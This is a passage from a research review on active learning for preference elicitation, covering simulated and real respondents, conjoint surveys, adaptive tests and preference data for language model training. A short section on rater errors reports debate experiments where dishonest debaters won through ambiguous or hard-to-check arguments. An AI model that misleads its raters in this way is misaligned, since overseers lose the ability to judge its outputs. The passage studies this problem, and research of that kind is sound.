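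Settling such a near-tie may not matter much, because the person would lose almost nothing by getting the slightly worse response. Zhao and Jun still count a mistake on a near-tie as heavily as any other. Under minimax regret, the learner would stop asking once the possible loss was small enough. A learner that combined this rule with Zhao and Jun's method could skip pairs whose answer is already clear and pairs whose answer hardly matters.

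## Simulated people who break the model's assumptions

Most tests of elicitation methods use simulated respondents who make the kinds of error the method was built to handle. Some researchers have instead simulated respondents who violate the method's assumptions, to find out when the questions it chooses no longer work better than random ones.

### Choosing between two patients

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. The paper studies moral preferences, such as which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. A typical question describes each patient by the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their weekly working hours and their time on the waiting list. Drawing partly on a study of real participants, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024),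 the team doubted the common assumptions that preferences stay fixed during questioning, that the hypothesis class can represent them, and that answers contain little noise.

Each simulated person scored patients by a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features. Every feature took a value from 1 to 10, and the program drew each weight at random between −1 and 1. After 5 to 50 questions to the person, the learner predicted their choices in 1,000 new comparisons. The team averaged the results over 50 simulated people per setting.

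The experiments compared random questions with two active methods, each of which picks from 1,000 random pairs. The boundary method picks the pair closest to the current dividing line between predicted choices, and the Bayesian method picks the pair with the highest expected information gain. The same linear support vector machine then fits the weights for all three methods, so any difference in accuracy comes from the questions. When no assumption was violated, both active methods beat random questions in every setting.

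### Preferences that change partway through

In the next simulations, people changed their preferences once, after 10, 20 or 30 answers. Some kept only the feature that had mattered most to them, or one picked at random. Others began with a single feature and later considered all of them. The most drastic change was a switch to new random weights.

With five features, the Bayesian method often recovered. When people began using only their most important feature after 10 answers, it beat random questions again within 10 more answers. After a complete switch, it needed up to 20. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the 50 questions. Milder changes did less harm. Both active methods recovered well when people went from using every feature to using their top four.

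Part of the reason is that the fitting program counts every answer equally, so if the change comes after 30 answers, outdated answers are still a majority at question 50. With ten features, the learner also has twice as many weights to relearn as with five.

A change in preferences also makes old answers to random questions less informative, but it affects an active learner's old answers more. Suppose someone who weighed ten features starts considering only the most important one. By a rough calculation, about two-thirds of their old answers to random questions still match their new preferences. But an active learner has asked mostly about near-ties, and the person's answers to those are almost no evidence about their new weights. The learner finds near-ties more accurately the longer it has been learning, so a late change does more harm.

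Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding early answers or giving them less weight, but that wastes good data if the person's preferences haven't changed. *PEARL* (2026) tests a method that forgets selectively. In one simulation, the preferences of 75% of users moved toward their opposites over three rounds of training, then stayed fixed for seven. Every method performed much worse during the change. By the last round, the new method was 3.6 points ahead of a greedy one because it had kept exploring while preferences were changing. The paper leaves out preferences that never settle, calling them unrealistic, so its results don't show how a learner performs when respondents keep changing.

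In both studies, the questions don't affect how the simulated people change. If hard choices make real people change their minds, the simulations understate the problem for active learners.

### Preferences that the learner can't represent

Keswani and colleagues also kept the linear learner and gave the simulated people other kinds of utility function.

Some simulated people made choices with a shallow decision tree. For example, they might care whether a patient is over 50 but not about the exact age. A linear rule can't represent this, because it treats the step from 51 to 80 as larger than the step from 49 to 51. With few features, active learning did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse. With many features, the Bayesian method was marginally ahead after 30 questions.

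Other simulated people let features interact, for instance by giving dependents more weight when the patient was young. Both active methods kept their lead as long as there were far fewer interactions than features. Accuracy fell for every method as the number of interactions grew.

In the last version, the simulated people used features that the learner couldn't see. The more features were missing, the lower the accuracy and the smaller the gap between active and random questions. Hidden features limit how much better questions can help. By a rough calculation, even a learner that knows the weights of all the visible features exactly will mispredict about 10% of choices if one of ten features is hidden, and about 25% if five are hidden.

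Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, found the same pattern in simulations of people using assistive robots, such as powered leg braces. Leaving out a feature that mattered sharply increased the error, while adding irrelevant ones did only modest harm. A linear learner's error stayed above 10%, however many questions it asked. A more flexible learner's error after 1,000 questions was between 6.4% and 7.7% across the different types of formula used to simulate people's preferences.

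To reach 10% error on a test set that included many close calls, the flexible learner needed 958 random questions, 563 chosen by expected information gain, or 413 chosen by the paper's own method, which looks one step ahead. Each question requires about two minutes with the robot, so even the best method would take almost 14 hours. With clearer choices in the test set, about 50 questions were enough. Information gain lost its advantage over random choice as the number of features grew, and needed more questions at the highest number tested. Park and Collins suggest that it tended to select questions from unfamiliar regions, where the learner's hypotheses disagree only because they extrapolate differently.

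A learner can also begin with false beliefs about a feature. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated people who teach a robot arm by demonstration but ignore some features, such as how close a hot drink comes to a bystander. A robot that treats the demonstrations as reliable draws false conclusions about those features, and standard active learning then uses its first questions to correct them. Their method instead has the robot detect the ignored features and drop its beliefs about them before asking anything. This improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8% when there were few questions.

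### Noisy answers and noisy preferences

Keswani and colleagues simulated two kinds of noise. With *response noise*, a person works out both utilities correctly, but a random amount with standard deviation σ shifts the difference between them. With *preference noise*, the person's weights vary from one question to the next, each with standard deviation σ/√d, where d is the number of features.

The Bayesian method outperformed random questions even when response noise was high, and at σ = 2 it was ahead after as few as 20 questions. The boundary method was ahead only when the noise was small. Like other forms of uncertainty sampling, it can pick two patients who hardly differ, and then the noise determines the answer. With preference noise, neither active method did much better than random questions unless σ was small.

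One reason for the contrast is how each type of noise affects the difference in utility. Write z for the list of differences between the two patients' features and |z| for its length. The noise in the utility difference then has standard deviation

response noise: σ

preference noise: σ|z| / √d

Under response noise, a learner can get more reliable answers by asking about larger differences. Suppose someone gives a weight of 1 to years of life and 0.8 to dependents. Patient A is ahead by k on years of life and patient B is ahead by k on dependents, so A is better by 0.2k. With response noise of σ = 1, the person chooses A 58% of the time when k = 1 and 79% of the time when k = 4. Under preference noise, where each weight instead varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the person chooses A 61% of the time in both cases, because the noise grows in proportion to k. Information gain favors large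 trade-offs, but preference noise removes most of their benefit.

The other reason is that the same σ produces very different amounts of noise for the two types. For random pairs in this simulation, |z|/√d is about 4, so preference noise is about four times as large as response noise. With ten features and σ = 2, response noise makes roughly 8% of answers to random questions wrong, and preference noise roughly 26%. Keswani and colleagues report their results by σ, not by error rate, so it isn't clear how much of the contrast comes from the type of noise rather than the amount, which a comparison at equal error rates would show.

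Park and Collins also found that active learning can tolerate noise. In their simulations, noise made every method need more questions, but it increased the relative advantage of the active methods.

### Teachers who mislead a simulated robot

Other researchers measure the damage by how well a robot learns a task. *B-Pref* uses tasks such as walking and pressing a button, where a known reward function defines success. Its simulated teachers compare short clips of the robot's behavior, and each has at most one flaw, so researchers can measure each flaw's effect separately. One teacher gets 10% of answers wrong, one follows the Bradley–Terry model, one skips pairs in which neither clip is good, and one calls close pairs equal. A short-sighted teacher gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two-thirds of the weight.

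Wrong answers did the most damage in the benchmark. Skipped questions and declared ties did little harm, and on a hard task with a four-legged robot, teachers who skipped questions or declared ties were more useful than a perfect teacher who always picked a winner. On that task, asking about the pairs the learner was least sure of worked better than asking about random pairs, even though more of the uncertain pairs turned out to be ties. Choosing a varied set of pairs was no better than choosing at random. Softening the training labels to allow for 10% random answers, much as Christiano and colleagues had done, barely helped.

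A teacher who makes mistakes at a fixed rate is just as likely to be wrong about an obvious pair as about a close one. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that, unlike answers with Bradley–Terry noise, this teacher's answers can't be explained by any reward function. A program can therefore find such mistakes by looking for answers that conflict with the rest. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME, a leading filter of this kind, on errors that follow a pattern. The table shows the robot's final score when 30% of answers were wrong (higher is better).

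| Which answers were wrong | Two-legged walker | Running "cheetah" | Four-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Those about clips that look alike | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Those the learner was least sure of | 498 | 182 | 195 |

Patterned errors did more harm than random ones on two of the three robots and less on the third. The scores are averages over five runs, which varied a lot. Methods without a filter often did as well as RIME or better. On the cheetah, RIME came first in 6% of the comparisons.

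The last row matters most for active learning, because it covers the pairs an active learner asks about. But the simulation is harsher than real confusion. The simulated teacher is wrong about every pair below a certain level of confidence, while a person who couldn't tell the clips apart would guess and be right about half the time.

Li and colleagues also used a small vision-language model as the teacher in a pole-balancing task. The model got 46% of comparisons wrong, yet the learner scored −201, far better than the −2,237 it scored with the same share of random errors. Most of the model's mistakes were between nearly identical images, where a wrong choice matters little. The error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much errors harm learning. *TREND* (2025) reports good results with up to 40% wrong answers, using three reward models that pick out reliable answers for one another,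 but it also needs expert demonstrations. Li and colleagues couldn't test it on patterned errors because its code wasn't available.

Consistent bias is harder to filter out than random noise. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained a model to predict the ratings of simulated people, then replaced some of them with biased raters. The model tolerated some random noise, but it explained less than 40% of the variation in ratings when half the raters scored everything too high or too low, or used only a narrow part of the scale.

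### Small errors in the model of the person

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the preferences it infers. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various known biases and found that the biases harmed inference much less than assuming the wrong bias did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further off. A learner that assumes she can see both will infer that she doesn't much want the larger one.

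Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved two results about learning from demonstrations. The first is that even an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can lead the learner to infer a badly wrong reward function. For example, suppose the data contain a single action, a throttle setting of 0.731. The person who chose it behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that under one particular reward function she is much more likely to choose settings very close to 0.731. That range is so narrow that her overall behavior hardly changes, but the observed action is now strong evidence for that reward function, and the learner misses it.

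The example is contrived, since the person's quirk has to match the data exactly. The second result rules out such quirks by assuming that the logarithm of the probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making it more rewarding still can't reverse that. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

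where c measures how strongly the curve bends. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or had false beliefs about how a spacecraft or a character on a grid would move. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the model. The same was true when they used a program trained to imitate ten real players of a lunar landing game.

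The bound is less reassuring for active learning because it averages the model's error over the situations in the data, and an active learner chooses those situations. If the model describes people worst on close calls, asking mostly about close calls raises that average. The bound also covers only the reward parameters. Hong and colleagues note that in some environments, small errors in a reward function cause large errors in behavior.

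### Checking simulated errors against real ones

A simulation can show how a given error affects a learner, but not whether people make that error. Two recent papers compared simulated people with real people and found large differences.

*Q-OIL* (2026) recorded eight people on three tasks as they supervised a robot arm and took over when it went wrong. The participants tended to step in when the robot seemed to be making slow progress, and their corrections were far from ideal. Both findings contradicted assumptions in earlier simulations about when people step in and how well they then steer, so a method tuned on those simulations might not work as well with real users.

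*PRISM-X* (2026) compared people who rated chatbot responses with language models simulating users. Both favored longer responses to a similar degree, but the simulated users were far more influenced by where a response appeared on the screen. A researcher who tested an elicitation method only on simulated users would overestimate how much position matters to people, and might reject a method that works well with real users.

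## What real people's answers show

Researchers can measure real errors by asking the same people the same questions many times. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, the kidney-allocation study that Keswani and colleagues drew on for their simulations, did this over two weeks.

### Up to twenty answers to the same question

Participants recruited online chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They were shown 60 pairs in each of ten daily sessions, and six of those pairs appeared in every session. Three of the six were meant to be easy and three were meant to be contested. The team swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeats harder to notice. The first study analyzed answers from 19 people. The second analyzed answers from 52 people and showed each repeated pair twice per session, so one person could answer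 it up to 20 times. The table gives the second study's results.

| Repeated pair | Answers that favored the more popular patient | Answers that matched the person's own usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Contested 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Contested 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Contested 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

People therefore went against their own usual choice about 1% of the time or less on easy pairs, and 12% to 14% of the time on contested ones. In the first study, only one pair was truly contested, and people went against their usual choice on it 10% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%, which is wider than its tables support. The measure slightly understates inconsistency because each person's usual choice is determined from the same answers. Someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would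 go against their "usual choice" 41% of the time on average, rather than 50%.

Careless clicking, haste and complexity don't explain these reversals. Participants in the second study were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time. On contested pairs, people took 11 to 14 seconds on average over answers that went against their usual choice, and 9 to 10 seconds over the rest. The first easy pair was as complex as the contested pairs, since its patients also differed on all five features.

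Consistency depended on how close the choice was. The team fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and found that people were more consistent on contested pairs when the model's scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this correlation may come from how the scores were fitted. Repeated pairs supplied a fifth of the answers used in the fit, so a person who wavered on one of these pairs would pull its two scores together. But the large gap in consistency between easy and contested pairs doesn't depend on the fitted scores.

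An active learner that tailors its questions to each person would probably get less consistent answers than this, because it would choose pairs that are close calls for that person. The contested pairs were ones on which people disagreed with each other, and many participants had no trouble with them. On each of these pairs, between a quarter and two-fifths of people gave the same answer every time, while about 15% gave their usual answer less than 70% of the time.

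Even so, the contested pairs were worth asking about. A question that 99% of people answer the same way provides at most 0.08 bits about any one person. By a rough calculation, an answer to a contested pair provided 0.3 to 0.4 bits, even after allowing for the reversals. Inconsistency of this size slows active learning, but it still works as long as the learner expects noisy answers when the options are close. A learner that assumes the same error rate for everyone would trust some participants far too much and others too little.

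### Changing minds or wavering?

The kidney study also tested whether people changed how they decided from one session to the next. The team trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of the pairs.

Some of that disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. To find out how much, the team simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule without error. Models of these respondents agreed on 89% of pairs, and the team treats the difference between simulated and real respondents as evidence that real people change how they decide.

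The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. A person whose priorities never change but who wavers on close calls would also produce models that agree less than 89% of the time. A better comparison would give the invented respondents the same rate of reversals as the real ones. Distinguishing wavering from changed priorities matters because giving old answers less weight helps only if priorities have changed.

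The study also found that models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, only slightly less than models of the same person did. The real difference is probably larger, because the team trained each same-person model on a single session but trained the models it compared across people on all of a person's sessions. Having so much less data was bound to lower agreement between the single-session models.

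The participants were a small group of mostly American volunteers with nothing at stake. Doctors or kidney patients might waver less, or waver over different cases.

### When the next question depends on the last mistake

Market researchers have used adaptive questions on real customers since the late 1970s. In *conjoint analysis*, they show people products with different combinations of features and estimate how much those people value each feature. In one popular program, Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, people rate how strongly they prefer one product over another. The program chooses pairs that it currently estimates the person likes about equally. It accounted for 37% of its maker's sales in 2001.

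Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, showed that choosing questions this way biases the results, even when people's errors average out to zero. Suppose a customer values an organic label on a jar of honey at $3 and local origin at $2. The shop first asks how much more she values the label than the origin. It then asks her directly about whichever feature looks less valuable from her answer, because that question is closer to a tie. To get the value of the other feature, it adds the gap she reported.

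If she overstates the gap, the shop asks about the origin and adds too much to get the value of the label. If her error reverses the order, the shop asks about the label instead, then gets the value of the origin by adding a gap when it should have subtracted one. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation $2, both values come out $0.70 too high on average, which is 23% for the label and 35% for the origin. If the shop fixed both questions in advance, neither value would be biased.

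In Hauser and Toubia's simulation of 1,000 people answering 20 questions each, estimates were 11% to 18% too high, and the least valuable features had the largest percentage errors. When Hauser and Toubia kept the same questions but drew new random errors for the answers, the bias disappeared. The bias therefore came from the link between each question and the errors in earlier answers that had led to it, not from the questions alone.

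A study of laptop bags found a similar but less clear pattern among real customers. In the study, 88 people answered a fixed set of questions and 80 answered adaptive ones. The estimated values of features were about 40% higher on average with adaptive questions. The estimate for a handle was $15.54 with fixed questions and $27.91 with adaptive ones, so a company that planned to charge $20 for it would have reached opposite decisions depending on which questions it used. Chance may account for some of the gap, since the two groups were different people. The tendency for less valuable features to have larger errors wasn't statistically significant.

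In the laptop data, Hauser and Toubia estimated that random error was 16% larger on the adaptive questions. Like the kidney study, this suggests that people's answers get less reliable when a learner selects close calls, contrary to the old argument that people think harder about hard questions and make fewer mistakes.

### Does the bias matter?

Liu and colleagues replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* (2007) that the bias can be ignored once the answers are in. Write θ for the customer's values, x for each question and y for its answer. Then the probability of everything that happened in the survey is

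P(questions and answers | θ) = product over t of P(x_t | earlier questions and answers) × P(y_t | x_t, θ)

The first factor describes how the program picks its next question. The program bases this choice only on the earlier questions and answers, so the factor is the same for every θ and cancels when the learner compares hypotheses. The learner can therefore draw the same conclusions from the answers as if someone had fixed the questions in advance.

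This is compatible with the honey example because Hauser and Toubia ask what would happen on average if one customer took the survey many times, while Liu and colleagues ask what to conclude from the one set of answers the shop has. A learner that starts with accurate probabilities for customers' values and a correct model of their errors will be right on average across customers, even though its estimates for a particular customer may be biased.

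Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, turn this into practical conditions. Estimates approach the truth as answers accumulate if the survey starts with questions that don't depend on the person's preferences and the analysis uses every answer. It is easy to break the second condition by accident, by leaving out answers that influenced later questions. Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, for instance, first asks people how important each feature is, then uses those ratings to choose which pairs of products they compare. An analyst who studies only the comparisons leaves out the ratings that shaped them.

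Pooling people's answers can cause a different problem. If the shop asks each customer directly about the feature she values less, most of the direct answers about any feature come from people who don't care much for that feature. In a simulation of varied customers, Hauser and Toubia fitted one set of values to everyone's answers, and the estimates came out 41% too *low*. Methods that pull each person's estimate toward the group average had the same bias.

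Liu and colleagues' reply also depends on the learner's model being right. If the model is wrong, questions the learner chooses can still lead to worse estimates than random questions do, as in Sloman and colleagues' simulations.

### Surveys that allow for mistakes

Asking for a choice rather than a rating seems to help. Hauser and Toubia found no comparable bias in a simulation of adaptive choice questions. But they tested the polyhedron method, which discards any values inconsistent with an answer and so can't recover from a wrong choice. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, note that the original version of this method was more accurate than fixed questions when people made few errors, but not when they made many.

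Their remedy, the mixture of polyhedra, lowers the weight of values that disagree with an answer instead of discarding them. They used one error rate for everyone, estimated from a pretest, and found that predictions were about equally good across a wide range of assumed rates.

The researchers tried the method on more than 2,200 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each person completed two questionnaires, which let the team compare methods on the same people. The researchers describe the results as promising.

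Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues, in *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, limit the effect of mistakes by penalizing extreme values. After n questions, their learner picks the weights w that minimize

Σ (1 − z·w)² + (1/n)|w|²

where z is the difference in features between the chosen product and the rejected one. The second term keeps the weights small when there are few answers, so one early mistake can't push them far, and it fades as answers accumulate. The next question is a predicted tie that tests whatever combination of features the answers have so far said least about. In simulations and in an online experiment with 500 people, this method did better in most cases than the original discarding method and than standard questionnaires written in advance.

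These are among the more encouraging results for adaptive questions with real people. Standard fixed questionnaires are probably harder to beat than random questions, because specialists design them to be informative. But both teams were testing their own methods, on purchases that most people find easy to think about.

### Able students who start badly

An adaptive school or admission test picks each question to suit its current estimate of the candidate's ability. A strong candidate who gets the first few questions wrong is therefore given easy ones, and right answers to easy questions do little to raise the estimate. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, showed that early mistakes can leave able students with scores well below their ability even after 45 questions. Weak students who start with lucky guesses gain much less than able students lose through early mistakes.

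This asymmetry comes from the usual model of test answers, which allows for lucky guesses but treats a strong student's mistake on an easy question as nearly impossible. If the model gives a strong student a 99.75% chance of answering a question correctly and an average student 50%, a wrong answer is 200 times as likely from the average student, and it takes many correct answers to outweigh it. If the model instead assumes that nobody has more than a 98% chance of getting any question right, the ratio falls to about 23.

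Rulison and Loken found that combining a cap of this kind with weaker initial assumptions about ability let scores recover faster. The combination did slightly better than starting with questions that distinguish less sharply between strong and weak students. In *To Weight or Not to Weight*, Chang and Ying (2008) traced the problem mathematically to always choosing the most informative question, and recommended giving the first answers less influence on the score.

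The cap serves the same purpose as Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of preference answers are random. Discounting the first answers is riskier for a short questionnaire, where they may be a large share of the data.

### Active learning on crowd workers' answers

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 compare active and random questions using real people's answers. In one, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained neural networks to predict which of two clips of a simulated robot a person would prefer.

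Calculating expected information gain requires comparing the predictions of many plausible networks, and training each one separately is slow. Zhou and Biyik's method first trains one network on eight answers and records how its parameters change. It then keeps the 200 main directions of change and tracks its uncertainty only along those. After each new answer, it updates its estimate along these directions and can quickly draw 100 different networks from it.

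Zhou and Biyik compared their method with four others on 12 tasks. Each learner asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs, chosen either at random or by expected information gain. At first, a program with access to the true reward answered the questions, giving the wrong answer 5% to 15% of the time. Three of the five methods learned significantly faster when questions were chosen by information gain rather than at random. Zhou and Biyik's method was accurate but gained little from this (p = 0.077), and one method did slightly worse. The robots also behaved similarly whichever method had learned the reward, so better predictions of people's choices didn't improve performance.

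Crowd workers then answered the questions in place of the program. None of the five methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones, and none predicted the workers' choices well.

Zhou and Biyik think the likely reason is that the answers came from many people with different preferences. Their method tracks a single best guess and the uncertainty around it, so it can't represent two groups that want different things. If some workers preferred a fast robot and others a smooth one, the method would keep selecting pairs that set speed against smoothness, because the answers would never resolve its uncertainty about them.

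This explanation is plausible but untested. Crowd workers also make errors the program didn't, and they may have judged the clips by things the networks couldn't represent. Collecting all the answers from one person would help separate these causes. If active learning still failed to beat random questions, disagreement between people couldn't be the reason. For now, the result is stronger evidence about active learning with pooled answers than with one person's answers.

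### When raters make the same mistake

Repeating a question can't reveal systematic errors, which matter most when people judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, treats these errors as an open problem and lists possible causes, including limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. For example, a person who reads a program without running it may be unable to tell whether it works.

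Some of these errors are well documented, such as the bias toward longer responses in *PRISM-X*. AISI also cites OpenAI experiments in which people judged debates, and dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Researchers know much less about how common such errors are in ordinary rating work and which remedies reduce them.

One of AISI's questions about combining judgments is whether pooling several raters would help. If each of 11 raters independently has a 30% chance of choosing the worse answer, the majority will be wrong only 8% of the time. But if a bad answer is persuasive enough to fool each rater 70% of the time, the majority will choose it 92% of the time. Pooling makes the result more predictable, but improves it only when most raters would have been right.

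AISI also asks whether developers should give more weight to confident judgments. If a rater is wrong 10% of the time when sure and 40% of the time when unsure, a confident judgment should get about five times the weight of an unsure one. This weighting fails if the response that fools the rater also makes the rater feel sure. Discussion between raters could correct mistakes or spread them, and AISI lists the effect of discussion on training as another open question.

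AISI cites work suggesting that people should decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard, because more thought is unlikely to help. But participants in the kidney study took longest on hard pairs, where they were least likely to repeat their answers. Raters helped by weaker AI systems may ignore good advice or accept bad advice. They might also question the stronger model before judging its answer, which would make them the active learners. AISI asks whether people choose questions that reveal much about whether the answer is right.

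An active learner could make systematic errors more harmful. It selects pairs of responses that its reward model can't rank, and when the responses are beyond the raters' expertise, those may be the pairs that raters judge by length or tone. The same could happen when a model judges in place of a person.

AISI limits its questions to cases where an output's quality is knowable in theory, even if the rater can't see it. A developer could therefore include some pairs whose right answer it can establish separately, for instance by running the code. The raters' mistakes on those pairs would show how often they are wrong and what misleads them.

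## Experiments on preference data for language models

Training a language model can take tens of thousands of comparisons between responses, so choosing the comparisons well could save a lot of labeling. Most experiments on how to choose them use another model as the judge, because it can label that many quickly. These experiments can show whether a method learns the judge's preferences, but not whether people would share them.

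### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers can first fit a reward model to the comparisons, as with any other kind of choice. They then train the language model to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and π is the language model. The reference model π_ref is usually a copy of the language model from before this training. KL measures how much π differs from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

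*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. The formula above has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales. Any trained model therefore implies a reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt

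The constant cancels when two responses answer the same prompt. Developers can put this implied reward into the usual reward-model loss and train the language model directly. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves the probability of the rejected one, the implied rewards differ by 0.69. The model then predicts a 67% chance that the chosen response is preferred.

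A learner can select prompts, pairs of responses, or both. The responses can come from the model being trained or from other models. The learner can also decide which pairs need a paid label and which it can label itself.

### Many questions about the same post

Earlier attempts to choose comparisons by uncertainty had shown no benefit over random choice, and Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) found one reason for this in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. They used 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and estimated expected information gain from the disagreement among several small networks built on a language model.

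Retraining after every answer would take too long, so the learner selected its queries in batches. A learner that is uncertain about one pair of summaries is probably uncertain about other summaries of the same post, and because the scores don't change within a batch, it selects several of them at once. Only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct, and the learner did no better than random choice on Reddit posts.

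The team's method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen and updates it after every pick. To predict preferences equally well, it needed 33% fewer labels than random selection for Reddit posts and 68% fewer for news articles, which were not in the pool. The saving on Reddit posts was about the same when the team built the networks on models with 70 billion and 140 billion parameters.

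These savings look large next to the gain in accuracy. On Reddit posts, the average log loss fell only from about 0.63 to 0.61 as labels accumulated, while always predicting 50% would score 0.69. When a learning curve is this flat, matching even a tiny improvement can take thousands more labels. BAL-PM is unusual in using real people's answers, but the team didn't train a language model on the result, so the experiment doesn't show whether better predictions would lead to better responses.

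### Random choice during online training

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the final language model. It was trained with online DPO, in which the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge compares some pairs, and the model trains on the judge's preferences before writing more. Each run used about 10,000 comparisons.

The active strategy builds on a 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues. It first keeps the prompts for which the model's responses have the highest entropy. From the responses to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. The baseline picks pairs at random from the same model's responses.

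The main measure was how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. The table shows this win rate, averaged over three runs, for every setting in which the judge was a model from the GPT-5 family.

| Task and trained model | Judge | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5 mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5 mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
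| Harmlessness, Gemma 2B | GPT-5 mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Random choice did better than active learning in all six settings, and in two of them the actively trained model did slightly worse than the model it started from. Results were more mixed with three smaller reward models as judges. Random choice had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge.

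Active selection was also slower, taking 181 seconds on a GPU for one cycle of choosing and training, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model's own responses are already varied and relevant, which leaves little to gain from selecting among them. They tested one active strategy on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a different strategy or a much larger model could give a different result.

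### Pairs with a large gap in quality

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favorable conclusion in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they collected responses from 30 models of very different ability, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. A group of small networks predicted a score for each response, with a margin of uncertainty, and the learner used these predictions to pick one pair of responses per prompt. Qwen 3 235B, a large language model, then scored both responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average counted as chosen. After every 64 prompts, the networks trained on the new answers.

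DeltaUCB and DRTS are two proposed methods for finding pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest difference between the top of one response's plausible score range and the bottom of the other's. DRTS draws a random plausible score for every response and takes the response with the highest, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest.

Among the alternatives, InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, while DTS and MaxMinLCB look for the best responses. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. The UltraFeedback rule scores four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and assumes that the large model's is better, so it needs no judge.

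The team used each dataset to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The gains below are in percentage points over the starting model. For fine-tuning, they are averages over four benchmarks.

| Selection method | Responses scored per prompt | Average gap in judge's score | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
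| DRTS | 2 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.6 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Random | 2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |

The four methods with the largest gaps gave the largest gains from fine-tuning, while all three existing active methods gave smaller gains than random choice. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons beat 60,000 chosen at random, which is the basis for the paper's claim that it needs as little as one-sixth of the data. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match those trained on a full dataset without active selection.

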